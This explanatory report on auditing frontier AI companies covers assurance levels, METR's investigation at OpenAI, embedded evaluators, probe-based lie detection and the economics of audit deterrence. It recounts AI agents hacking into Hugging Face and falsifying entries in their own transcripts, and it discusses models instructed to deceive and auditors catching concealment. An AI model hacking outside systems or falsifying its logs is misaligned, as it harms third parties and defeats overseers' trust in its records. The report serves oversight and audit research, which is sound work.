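The wording of the opinion depends on how much work the auditor did. In other industries, auditors offer either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor mostly asks questions and looks for inconsistencies, then reports finding nothing to suggest a violation. For reasonable assurance, the auditor tests records and controls in enough depth to state that the company complied in all material respects. In the weights example, the policy and the interviews might support limited assurance, but reasonable assurance would also require the log, the storage bill and the attempted copies. Even with reasonable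 assurance, there is some risk that the auditor passes a company that did not comply.

The public can easily confuse limited assurance with reasonable assurance. "We found no evidence of unapproved copies" could come from an auditor who never opened the log. In Illinois, a finding that a developer "substantially complied" would read like reasonable assurance, so an auditor who only interviewed staff shouldn't sign one.

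### Four levels of assurance for AI companies

An auditor can assess one part of a company correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make it. The auditor may examine the flagship product while a riskier model runs internally, or the developer may change a filter after the audit. Components that are each safe may become dangerous when combined. A company may also protect its public interface well but leave its model weights exposed.

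The paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to rule out more of these errors at each higher level. Charnock and colleagues' levels, AL1 to AL3, grade an evaluator's access, while the AALs also grade the time spent, how much of the company the auditor examines, and how much deception the audit could catch.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Example of a conclusion | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
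| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; output probabilities; a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Can't detect intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; decision records; interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release rule for this model | Can catch cherry-picked results, but not hidden training runs or sophisticated fraud |
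| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Can catch most concealment, but not tampering with the monitoring itself or collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware inspections; several independent teams; unannounced visits | The company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Can catch even fairly small hidden runs, but not wholly new methods of evasion |

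An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and can't detect when its practice differs from its documents. Most criteria about conduct therefore need at least AAL-2. But an AAL-2 auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the areas they sampled are representative. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for cases where assuming this would be too risky, such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

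They estimate, with "very high uncertainty," that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year, and that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

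#### Objections and cheaper reviews

The dates for the upper levels look optimistic, because an auditor at those levels must know that nothing important is missing. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to establish this fully. An employee can carry weights out of a data center on a USB stick, and disabling one safety feature is a small change with large consequences.

Giving a whole audit a single assurance level can also mislead readers. An auditor might be almost certain which model they tested, because they checked its hash, but have only an engineer's word for how the company trained it. Stating an assurance level for each criterion would be more informative, though harder to summarize.

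Any fixed scheme can also turn into box-ticking as companies learn what auditors look for. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping an audit's goals stable, letting its methods change with the technology, and having a body inspect the auditors. Flexible methods give auditors more discretion, though, and companies could then choose lenient auditors.

A cheaper alternative is to review the developer's own written case for safety, as the evaluation group METR has done several times for Anthropic. In May 2026, without needing new experiments, METR found that a report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions (METR, 2026).

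Such a review can also distinguish safety from compliance. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Even if the danger was low, a compliance auditor would have to check whether Anthropic took any precautions required at that threshold.

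Outsiders could also concentrate on cases where something went wrong. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies log incidents in which AI agents act against their developers' intentions and have the most serious ones investigated in depth. This approach depends on companies recognizing and logging the incidents.

### What three investigators could conclude in six days

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research then worked from OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation, and those terms determined much of what the three could conclude.

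The investigators had planned two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out, for a total of six days. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. If they had stopped after the planned two days, their report would have been based on about a fifth of those transcripts, chosen by the company under investigation.

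The parties agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they had concealed their actions or collaborated. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the behavior. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes. It also excluded events before 26 June or after 13 July. The report can therefore support conclusions about how the agents behaved in that period, but not about whether OpenAI had followed its safety rules.

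The three investigators couldn't query the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read what the model had done but couldn't test how it would act under other conditions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release, so an audit of the company's public products would have missed it.

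They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could request data. To check for gaps, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each one. They estimated they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. Because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, this check was better at finding accidental gaps than deliberate ones.

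Over 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. An auditor who relies on AI agents' logs therefore needs copies that the agents can't alter. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents because the transcripts were so long, and they expect it still contains some errors.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. The private report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

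METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. That amount alone falls within Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. The investigators also say they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. This affected their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, they say, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about this.

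OpenAI says in its own report that the outside assessment informed its analysis. But METR did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was out of scope. The investigation therefore does not verify OpenAI's account.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a company can follow decisions as staff make them. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would bring in evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's. They can watch models during training, speak directly to staff and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build this capacity.

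In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced similar access for METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team received company equipment and workspace.

Embedded evaluators have an advantage in checking criteria about conduct, because someone who attended a release meeting doesn't have to reconstruct it from the minutes. The arrangement resembles AAL-3 in its length and closeness, but AAL-3 also requires that the auditor be paid by someone other than the audited company and have authority to examine any decision. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Evaluators who share an office with the company's staff for years may also become reluctant to embarrass them.

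#### Who controls publication

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the discussions who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. In response, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information.

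The companies fear that embedded evaluators will take secrets to rivals. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion include having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. Observation could harm an audit more than the ban would, because an engineer may not admit to breaking a rule while a colleague is listening. The ban is easier to justify, though it would shrink an already small pool of experts.

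Redaction is harder to settle because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that METR could publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, while EconoTimes noted that Anthropic could still require some redactions.

For example, METR freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

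Readers of such a report know the verdict but have to trust the auditor's reasons. Brundage and colleagues propose sending disputes over redaction to arbitration and having the auditor attest that any public summary is fair. A regulator with the full text could also check whether a redaction hides a violation.

### What the report must state

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope and exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusions and any reservations, the reasoning, and recommendations. They also want certifications to lapse when the conditions they were based on change. Readers of a compliance audit also need to know which version of the specification the auditor applied, what the auditor assumed, and who supplied the evidence.

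The table gives these items for the weights example, assuming the auditor traced the extra transfers to training data. A reader who saw only the word "pass" wouldn't know that six copies lacked approval or that the audit left out unfinished models.

| Item | Entry for the weights criterion |
|---|---|
| Specification | Security policy, version 3, in force all year |
| Criterion | Prior approval for at least 99% of copies; review of every exception within seven days |
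| Scope | Finished models, January to December; excludes training checkpoints, which the policy doesn't cover |
| Presumption | Non-compliance, unless the records show otherwise |
| Evidence from the developer | Policy, access log, approvals, reviews of exceptions, interviews |
| Evidence from elsewhere | Storage provider's bill; two attempted copies that the auditor watched |
| Assurance | Reasonable for logged copies; limited for the claim that no unlogged copies exist |
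| Result | Pass; 1,194 of 1,200 copies had prior approval, and staff reviewed the other six on time |
| Refusals and redactions | No refusals; the public version omits staff names and storage locations, neither of which affects the result |
| Auditor's ties to the developer | Who paid the auditor, how much, and any other business between them |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or sooner if the developer moves the weights or changes the approval rule |

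## Trading access against tests and computing power

An auditor who can't get enough of one resource may be able to make up for it with more of another. For example, a developer that won't reveal its model's activations might still allow thousands of extra queries. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured when such an exchange works by varying an auditor's access, number of queries and computing power together and recording how well the audit went at each combination.

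### A probe in place of an auditor

Nobody could hire human auditors to try thousands of combinations, so a small neural network called a probe takes the auditor's place. In outline, the method works as follows:

1. The researchers choose what the auditor has to find out and how to score the result.
2. They collect cases where they already know the right answer.
3. They pick one combination of access, queries and probe size, train a probe on some of the cases with only those resources, and score it on the rest.
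4. They repeat this for every combination, try several versions of the probe, and keep the best score for each combination.
5. They draw level curves, which join combinations with equal scores, as contour lines on a map join places of equal height.

A level curve shows which combinations of access and queries produce equally good audits. An auditor can make up for having less access by running more queries if both combinations lie on the same curve. If the curve runs parallel to a resource's axis, adding more of that resource doesn't improve the audit.

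At the lowest level of access, the auditor sees only the system's output. The next level adds the score or probabilities behind that output. Each further level adds one hidden layer (a stage of the calculation between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output.

| | Fairness gaps | Misreported answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited systems | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
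| What the probe decides | How far apart two groups' selection rates are | Whether the developer returned the answer to a different input | Whether a reply is a lie |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts from each model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
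| Score | Mean absolute error | AUROC | AUROC |

Mean absolute error is the average size of the auditor's mistakes:

MAE = (1/N) Σ | estimated gap − true gap |

If the true gaps of two systems are 0.10 and 0.30 and the auditor estimates 0.15 and 0.27, the absolute errors are 0.05 and 0.03, and the mean absolute error (MAE) is 0.04.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

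A detector with a high AUROC can still make many mistakes. Suppose the scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor sets the cutoff so that it flags 1% of honest replies. A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 then catches about 30% of lies, and one with an AUROC of 0.98 catches about 72%. If one reply in a hundred is a lie, more than half of the flagged replies are honest even at 0.98.

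### Fairness gaps

Each classifier in the fairness task takes five numbers, one of which marks a person's group. The researchers trained some classifiers to keep the gap between groups small and others to widen it, then tested the probe on classifiers that weren't used to train it.

With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while more access cut it by only 1 to 3. The gap the auditor is estimating is the difference between two averages of the system's outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information, and the auditor mostly needs more of them.

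Larger probes also cut the error, by 0.02 to 0.10, but this probably reflects the limits of small probes more than the computing power an audit needs. With 100 queries, the probe in the main experiment receives 5,450 numbers and has to learn how to calculate the gap in selection rates from them, and the smallest probes had only one or two neurons per layer. A real auditor can subtract one selection rate from the other, which takes almost no computing power.

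### Misreported answers

In the misreporting task, the developer sometimes returns the model's response to a different input. For example, if the auditor submits an applicant the model rejects, the developer might return the response for a similar applicant the model accepts. The simulated developer picks a substitute that the model is equally confident about, so that the swap is hard to notice.

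An auditor with only the prediction did no better than chance (0.50), whatever the number of queries or the size of the probe, because the word "accept" is the same for every applicant who receives it. The raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it keeps information about the input that later layers lose.

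These gains bring the average to about 0.69, which is still poor. The average includes audits with a single query per model, where the probe barely beat guessing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but larger probes rarely did.

The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In another version of the experiment, the developer picked the nearest input with the opposite prediction and did not try to match the model's confidence. Those inputs tended to be borderline cases, and the auditor could detect the swap almost every time from the raw score alone.

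A more determined developer could be harder to catch than either version of the simulated one, which returned real activations from the wrong input. The researchers didn't test forged activations. Goyal and colleagues expect activations from many layers to be harder to fake than one answer. An auditor who can't get those activations can still compare the answers the developer gives the auditor with those that ordinary accounts receive.

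### Lies by language models

For the lie task, the researchers used existing transcripts in which a user asks a language model whether a statement is true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city." In some, a hidden instruction tells the model to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model follows that instruction and misjudges a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the instruction.

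The table gives the average AUROC across the four models with the largest probe.

| Access | 100 transcripts | 560 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.698 | 0.806 | 0.863 |
| Adds word probabilities | 0.727 | 0.847 | 0.904 |
| Adds one hidden layer | 0.924 | 0.965 | 0.981 |
| Adds four more hidden layers | 0.942 | 0.981 | 0.993 |

An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer scores 0.92, compared with 0.90 for an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. An auditor with both 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer scores 0.98. Each additional layer adds 0.01 or less on average. With 3,000 transcripts, using a probe 25 times larger adds at most 0.035.

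But the comparison between 0.92 and 0.90 comes out differently from model to model:

| Model | One hidden layer, 100 transcripts | No hidden layers, 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.983 | 0.884 |
| Llama | 0.936 | 0.915 |
| Gemma | 0.930 | 0.932 |
| Mistral | 0.849 | 0.883 |

Without Qwen, the averages would be about 0.905 and 0.910, so a rule that one hidden layer helps more than 2,900 extra transcripts would be based largely on one model.

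The experiment also understates what an auditor could do with text alone. The probe received each reply as a compressed count of its words, so it could not look up facts. Every lie in this set is a wrong answer to a factual question, so an auditor with an encyclopedia could catch most of them from the text. An auditor without an encyclopedia could ask the model the same question again under neutral conditions. Access to hidden layers should help more with lies that are hard to check from outside, such as a model's false claims about what it knows.

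The probes did much worse on lies of that sort. The researchers tested them on three kinds of lie absent from the training data: denying knowledge of the answer to a dangerous question, choosing a wrong answer to one, and giving a false self-description. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on the new ones. For wrong answers to dangerous questions, it was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing.

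For probes that read hidden layers, increasing the number of training transcripts from 100 to 3,000 lowered the average score on new kinds of lie by 0.015 to 0.028. The probes may have learned to recognize traces of the instruction to deceive, which the new kinds of lie often lack. An auditor therefore needs labeled examples of the kind of lie the criterion covers, even with deeper access.

### Replacing queries when failures are rare

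Access can also reduce the number of queries an auditor needs to measure a very rare failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that finding no failures in an ordinary sample doesn't show whether the rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the word probabilities of two versions of a model, one from before safety training (M) and one from after it (N). They combine the two at every step of an answer:

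log p(u) = log p_M(u) + α [ log p_M(u) − log p_N(u) ] − log Z

Here u is a possible next token, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the safety-trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the earlier one. Values above 0 exaggerate what the safety training suppressed. The auditor finds a value of α at which failures are common, grades about 1,000 answers there, and uses the failures to estimate how quickly the failure rate falls as α decreases. The auditor then extends that trend to −1 to estimate the safety-trained model's failure rate.

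In one test, a model wrote code to compare secret tokens, and an answer failed if the code's running time could leak the secret. With α at 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed. Measuring the failure rates directly in the two original versions took a few hundred thousand answers.

Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. One of the misses put a failure rate of 8 in 100,000 at about 1 in 100,000, an error that could lead an auditor to wrongly pass the model. The evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and short pieces of code. The method also needs the full list of probabilities for every next token from both versions.

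Activations helped much less in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, where Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many answers at once and pause at intervals. At each early pause, they group the unfinished answers by their activations, copy answers from sparse groups and drop some from crowded ones. They then weight the answers to correct for the copying. For a toxic story that a very small model writes about once in 80,000 attempts, the best version needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling, while a version using different activations saved almost none. How many queries access can replace therefore depends heavily on the method and on which internals the auditor gets.

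### How far the measurements carry

The classifiers that Goyal and colleagues audited are tiny. Their first hidden layer has 32 neurons that read the five inputs directly, so that layer may be less useful for catching misreporting in a language model with dozens of layers. The researchers also tested language models of realistic size, but on only one task.

Probe size is also a narrow measure of computing power. Fitting a probe in the lie task, including the search for good settings, took about 23 seconds on one graphics chip. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, did about as well as the best neural probe almost everywhere. The small benefit of larger probes therefore doesn't show how much computing power would help an auditor who uses it to search for jailbreaks or run AI agents for days.

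The charts of level curves show the best of 64 runs, chosen by their scores on the test cases. An auditor can't choose this way because the right answers are unknown in a real audit. With text alone and 3,000 transcripts, the best run beat the average by 0.015 to 0.036 in one comparison, about the difference between 0.90 and 0.92. The figures in the two lie-detection tables are averages over all 64 runs, so this selection doesn't inflate them.

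The best score at each combination is only a lower bound, because a better method could also get more from the same resources. For example, the study's probes received each hidden layer compressed to 256 numbers. When the researchers gave logistic regression the whole layer instead, its AUROC with one layer and 3,000 transcripts was between 0.994 and 1.000 on all four models, compared with 0.964 to 0.996 for the neural probes. On Mistral, deeper layers added only 0.003 once the whole first layer was available, although they had seemed useful before.

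Skill matters for black-box methods too. The prompting techniques that worked best for Sheshadri and colleagues helped their AI agent only when another model generated many varied inputs for it. When the agent had to use these techniques itself, with the same access, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

Better methods could raise the score achieved with either more queries or more access, so the true exchange rate between the two could be more favorable to either the auditor or the developer than the measured rate.

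### Negotiating access

Even rough exchange rates give the two sides something to bargain with besides "more" and "less" access. A negotiation could go as follows:

1. For each criterion, the auditor asks whether the outputs could settle it. If so, the auditor asks for more queries before asking for internals.
2. The auditor sets the audit quality needed, based on the harm from a false pass and a false fail.
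3. The auditor looks for combinations that reached that quality on similar systems. Drawing the curves requires every level of access, so researchers would usually have to do it on open models.
4. The developer chooses among those combinations, since it knows which disclosures would hurt it most.
5. Both sides agree in advance what happens if the chosen combination falls short on the developer's own model.

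Suppose a developer promises that its chatbot won't lie to customers, and the auditor wants a probe with an AUROC of 0.98. The developer offers the text of 3,000 labeled transcripts, which reached only 0.863 in the study. It then adds word probabilities, which would raise the AUROC to 0.904.

The auditor asks for five hidden layers and 560 transcripts, a combination that reached 0.981. The developer objects that five layers reveal too much about its model, so they settle on one layer and 3,000 transcripts, 2,440 more than the auditor first requested, which also reached 0.981.

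The developer can also protect the remaining layer. The probes in the study used an average over the whole reply, compressed to 256 numbers, so the developer could average and compress the data on its own servers and release only the result. The auditor would then need to confirm that the numbers came from the right reply, for example by repeating some of the calculations on site.

The contract needs a fallback because the developer's model may resemble Mistral, on which a probe using one layer and 3,000 transcripts scored only 0.961. The contract could require the developer to open the other four layers if the probe scores below 0.98. Adding those layers raised the score on Mistral to 0.989.

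The auditor also needs about 1,500 more labeled transcripts for testing, including kinds of lies the probe wasn't trained on. If the probe scores 0.67 on those unfamiliar lies, the auditor shouldn't use it to clear the chatbot, however well it does on familiar ones. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should also receive tooling and computing power, and the contract can cover those too.

In Illinois, where the auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary," both sides could use figures like these. The auditor could argue that one hidden layer is necessary, and the developer could argue that the other four aren't unless the first proves insufficient. If the developer refuses every combination that reaches the required quality, the auditor can still report what the weaker evidence supports, but at a lower assurance level and with the refusal on record.

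## Deciding how often and how hard to inspect

Once the two sides agree on access, someone has to decide how often to audit each developer and how thoroughly. Some laws fix the frequency. New York City, Illinois and the Digital Services Act (DSA) all require yearly audits. According to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), 19 providers published their first DSA reports at the end of 2024. Such laws leave only the depth to choose, while a regulator that picks its own targets has to choose both frequency and depth.

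### What audits cost

The publicly available figures cover very different things. *Required Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, draws on comments from companies and advocates about AI audits. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites estimates for the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) covers the Commission's own spending on enforcing the DSA.

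| What the money pays for | Amount | Date and source |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited assurance) audit of a frontier company | $300,000 to $600,000 | January 2026, estimate by Brundage and colleagues |
| AAL-2 (moderate assurance) audit | $1 million or more | Same |
| AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit | Several million dollars a year | Same |
| Three investigators at OpenAI for six days | No fee, but about $400,000 in free model credits | 2026, METR |
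| Building capacity for embedded evaluators at Anthropic | At least $1 billion each from Anthropic and Accenture over five years | September 2026, Anthropic |
| An AI audit in general | "Hundreds of thousands of dollars" | Trade group's estimate, cited by NTIA in March 2024 |
| All compliance with the EU AI Act, for some types of system | Up to €400,000 | 2024 estimate, cited by Marino and Lane |
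| Fee-funded supervision of 24 platforms and search engines | €42.56 million and about 138 full-time staff | 2025 accounts, European Commission |

The last row comes to about €1.8 million and six staff per service. The total covers investigations, computer systems and outside expertise, including €5 million for advice on intellectual property. It excludes what the platforms pay their own auditors, so it isn't the price of a DSA audit.

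The European Commission collected €58 million in fees from the largest platforms, some of which sued over them (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission gathered €58m in fees for supervising digital platforms*). It spent about €15.6 million less than it collected, partly because it hired staff later than planned. Staff costs still rose from 30% of its total DSA enforcement costs in 2024 (€50.11 million, according to the Commission) to 52% in 2025 (€46.14 million).

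The "hundreds of thousands" estimate came from the US Chamber of Commerce's technology center. Another group replied that audits cost little compared with developing the system, and a third commenter said that the cost varies widely with the size of the company and the complexity of its data. These claims are compatible, since a $500,000 audit would cost a company at the Illinois threshold 0.1% of its revenue but could ruin a start-up.

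Much of the cost is expert labor. The AI company Hugging Face told NTIA that auditors need technical, legal and social expertise, as well as labeled data and computing power. NTIA lists ways to spend less, such as sharing the cost of writing audit standards and letting auditors run specific queries on the data instead of obtaining all of it.

The most quoted figure for Europe is that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system. Marino and Lane take it from a 2021 estimate by Laurer and colleagues, made when the Act was still a draft, and repeat it without stating its assumptions. The figure is a maximum and covers all compliance work, not only audits.

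A percentage of a system's cost is a poor guide to the price of an audit, since reading a security policy takes about as long whether the model was cheap or expensive to train. Seventeen percent of a €1 million system is €170,000, which is plausible. For a €100 million model, it would be €17 million, many times what Brundage and colleagues expect even a moderate audit to cost.

### When an audit deters a violation

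A developer that cares only about money will comply if the penalty it expects is at least as large as what it would save by breaking the rule:

a × d × P ≥ S

Here a is the chance of an audit in a given year, d is the chance that the audit detects the violation, P is the penalty, and S is the year's saving. The penalty includes any fine and everything else the developer would lose, such as customers.

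If a developer saves $2 million a year by breaking a rule, an audit detects the violation 80% of the time and the penalty is $10 million, the developer must be audited in at least 2/(0.8 × 10), or one in four, years to cancel the expected gain. At that rate, a developer that broke the rule every year would go five years on average before an audit exposed it, and would save an average of $10 million in that time, the same amount as the penalty.

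If the penalty is $1 million, the formula gives an audit rate of 2.5, which is impossible. Even with an audit every year that never missed anything, the developer would be $1 million better off breaking the rule.

False fails weaken deterrence, because a compliant developer then risks the penalty too. If auditors wrongly fail a compliant developer with probability α, the condition becomes

a × (d − α) × P ≥ S

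With α at 5%, the required rate in the first example rises from 25% to about 27%. An audit that failed compliant and noncompliant developers equally often would not deter violations.

With 20 developers and audits at $500,000 each, a regulator that audits one developer in four would spend $2.5 million a year instead of the $10 million needed to audit them all. Raising the penalty to $40 million would cut the required rate to one in 16, but a compliant developer that was wrongly failed would then owe $40 million, so this only makes sense if audits rarely make that mistake.

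#### Actual penalties

The maximum DSA fine is large enough to deter most violations. For a platform with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum of 6% is €600 million. If yearly audits detected 80% of violations and every detected violation drew the maximum fine, a violation would have to save the platform at least €480 million to be worth the risk.

Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), of KPMG, report that the first DSA fine, against X in December 2025, was €120 million. A platform anticipating a fine of that size would expect to profit from any violation worth more than €96 million a year. The fine against X was still the only one at the end of 2025, although the Commission had opened 19 formal proceedings since 2023.

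The condition therefore needs another factor, f, for the chance that a detected violation leads to a penalty:

a × d × f × P ≥ S

With a saving of $2 million, 80% detection and a $10 million penalty, f has to be at least 25% even with annual audits of every developer. European data protection authorities may fall well short of that. Only 1.3% of their cases from 2018 to 2023 ended in a fine, according to a figure quoted in *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026). Some of those cases presumably involved no violation, so the share of proven violations that led to a fine is higher, but the authorities have also issued reprimands instead of fines after confirming a breach.

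Illinois has the opposite problem, because its maximum penalty is low. A developer that skips its audit risks up to $1 million for a first violation, and an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more. Skipping the first audit could be cheaper than buying an AAL-2 audit, if the developer ignores the damage to its reputation. The $3 million maximum for later violations changes that. An AAL-1 audit costs less than even the first-violation maximum, so the law gives developers a much clearer financial reason to buy a shallow audit than a deep one.

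In New York City, deterrence depends almost entirely on how the city counts violations. If a bias audit cost $20,000, an employer would save money by skipping it unless the city imposed at least 14 penalties at the $1,500 maximum.

The chance of detection is the hardest of these quantities to estimate, because nobody knows how many violations auditors miss. For example, EU DisinfoLab (2025) describes a Dutch court ruling that design features of Meta's platforms broke the DSA, although the required audits had not found those features non-compliant. The court and the auditor may have read the rules differently, but a company deciding whether to comply would see that an audit can take place on schedule and still leave a violation unpunished.

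### How many inspections each audit needs

Lin and colleagues assume that the auditor can improve detection by spending more. Their model concerns the right, in European and Chinese law, to have a company delete one's personal data. Deleting the stored copy doesn't remove the data's influence on an AI model already trained on it, and retraining a large model from scratch costs too much. The developer can instead use "machine unlearning," which adjusts the weights to remove most of the influence. But this makes the model less accurate, so the developer has a reason to do it badly.

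The number ε measures how well the data was deleted by comparing the adjusted model with one retrained without that data. For any set of possible models, the chance that unlearning produces one of them is at most e^ε times the chance that retraining does, plus a tiny allowance δ, and the same holds in reverse. When ε is zero, the results of unlearning and retraining are practically indistinguishable, and a larger ε means weaker deletion.

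Each inspection is a statistical test for leftover influence. The definition of ε limits how good any such test can be:

false-alarm rate + e^ε × miss rate ≥ 1 − δ

If false alarms and δ are both close to zero, the best possible test misses with probability e^(−ε), which is 61% when ε is 0.5. The auditor runs m independent inspections and fails the developer if any of them finds a trace, so

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−mε)

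The auditor in the model earns the fine p when it detects a violation and pays c for each inspection. Its expected surplus is

p(1 − e^(−mε)) − mc

Another inspection is worthwhile as long as it adds more to expected fines than it costs. The two are equal when pεe^(−mε) = c, which gives the best number of inspections:

m = (1/ε) ln(pε/c)

If pε is no larger than c, the best number of inspections is zero. The table uses ε = 0.5 and a cost of $10,000 per inspection.

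| Fine | Best number of inspections | Chance of detection | Cost of inspections | Expected fine revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 7.8 | 98% | $78,000 | $980,000 |
| $50,000 | 1.8 | 60% | $18,000 | $30,000 |
| $20,000 | 0 | 0% | $0 | $0 |

A fractional number of inspections is an average, so 7.8 means eight in most audits and seven in the rest. If the fine were $20,000, one inspection would cost $10,000 and bring in about $7,900 on average.

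#### Diminishing returns

The first inspection raises the chance of detection from zero to 39%, while the eighth raises it only from 97.0% to 98.2%. With a $1 million fine, the eighth inspection is worth about $11,900 and a ninth would be worth about $7,200, which is less than it would cost.

Each additional inspection or increase in fines also affects the developer less than the last. As deletion becomes more thorough, each further improvement reduces the model's accuracy more, so the developer resists it more. In a simulation based on a small classifier of handwritten digits, raising fines above roughly twice the cost of one inspection brought little improvement. That threshold probably won't apply to other models, but the result is a reason to check whether a higher fine changes behavior before relying on it.

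Lin and colleagues also find that it may be best for the auditor to inspect less as people make more deletion requests. The developer loses more accuracy when it has more data to remove, and it deletes less thoroughly, which makes the violation easier to detect. In the simulation, with a fine 20 times the cost of an inspection, the best number of inspections fell once requests covered more than 4.5% of the data. They point out that China, which has steep fines, in 2025 reduced how often companies must audit their handling of personal data, while some European countries stepped up audits. These two cases can't test the theory, because governments change audit rules for many reasons.

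The result would also do little to reassure the people who asked for deletion, because the model retains more of their data even though the auditor saves money and catches more violations.

#### Announcing the number of inspections

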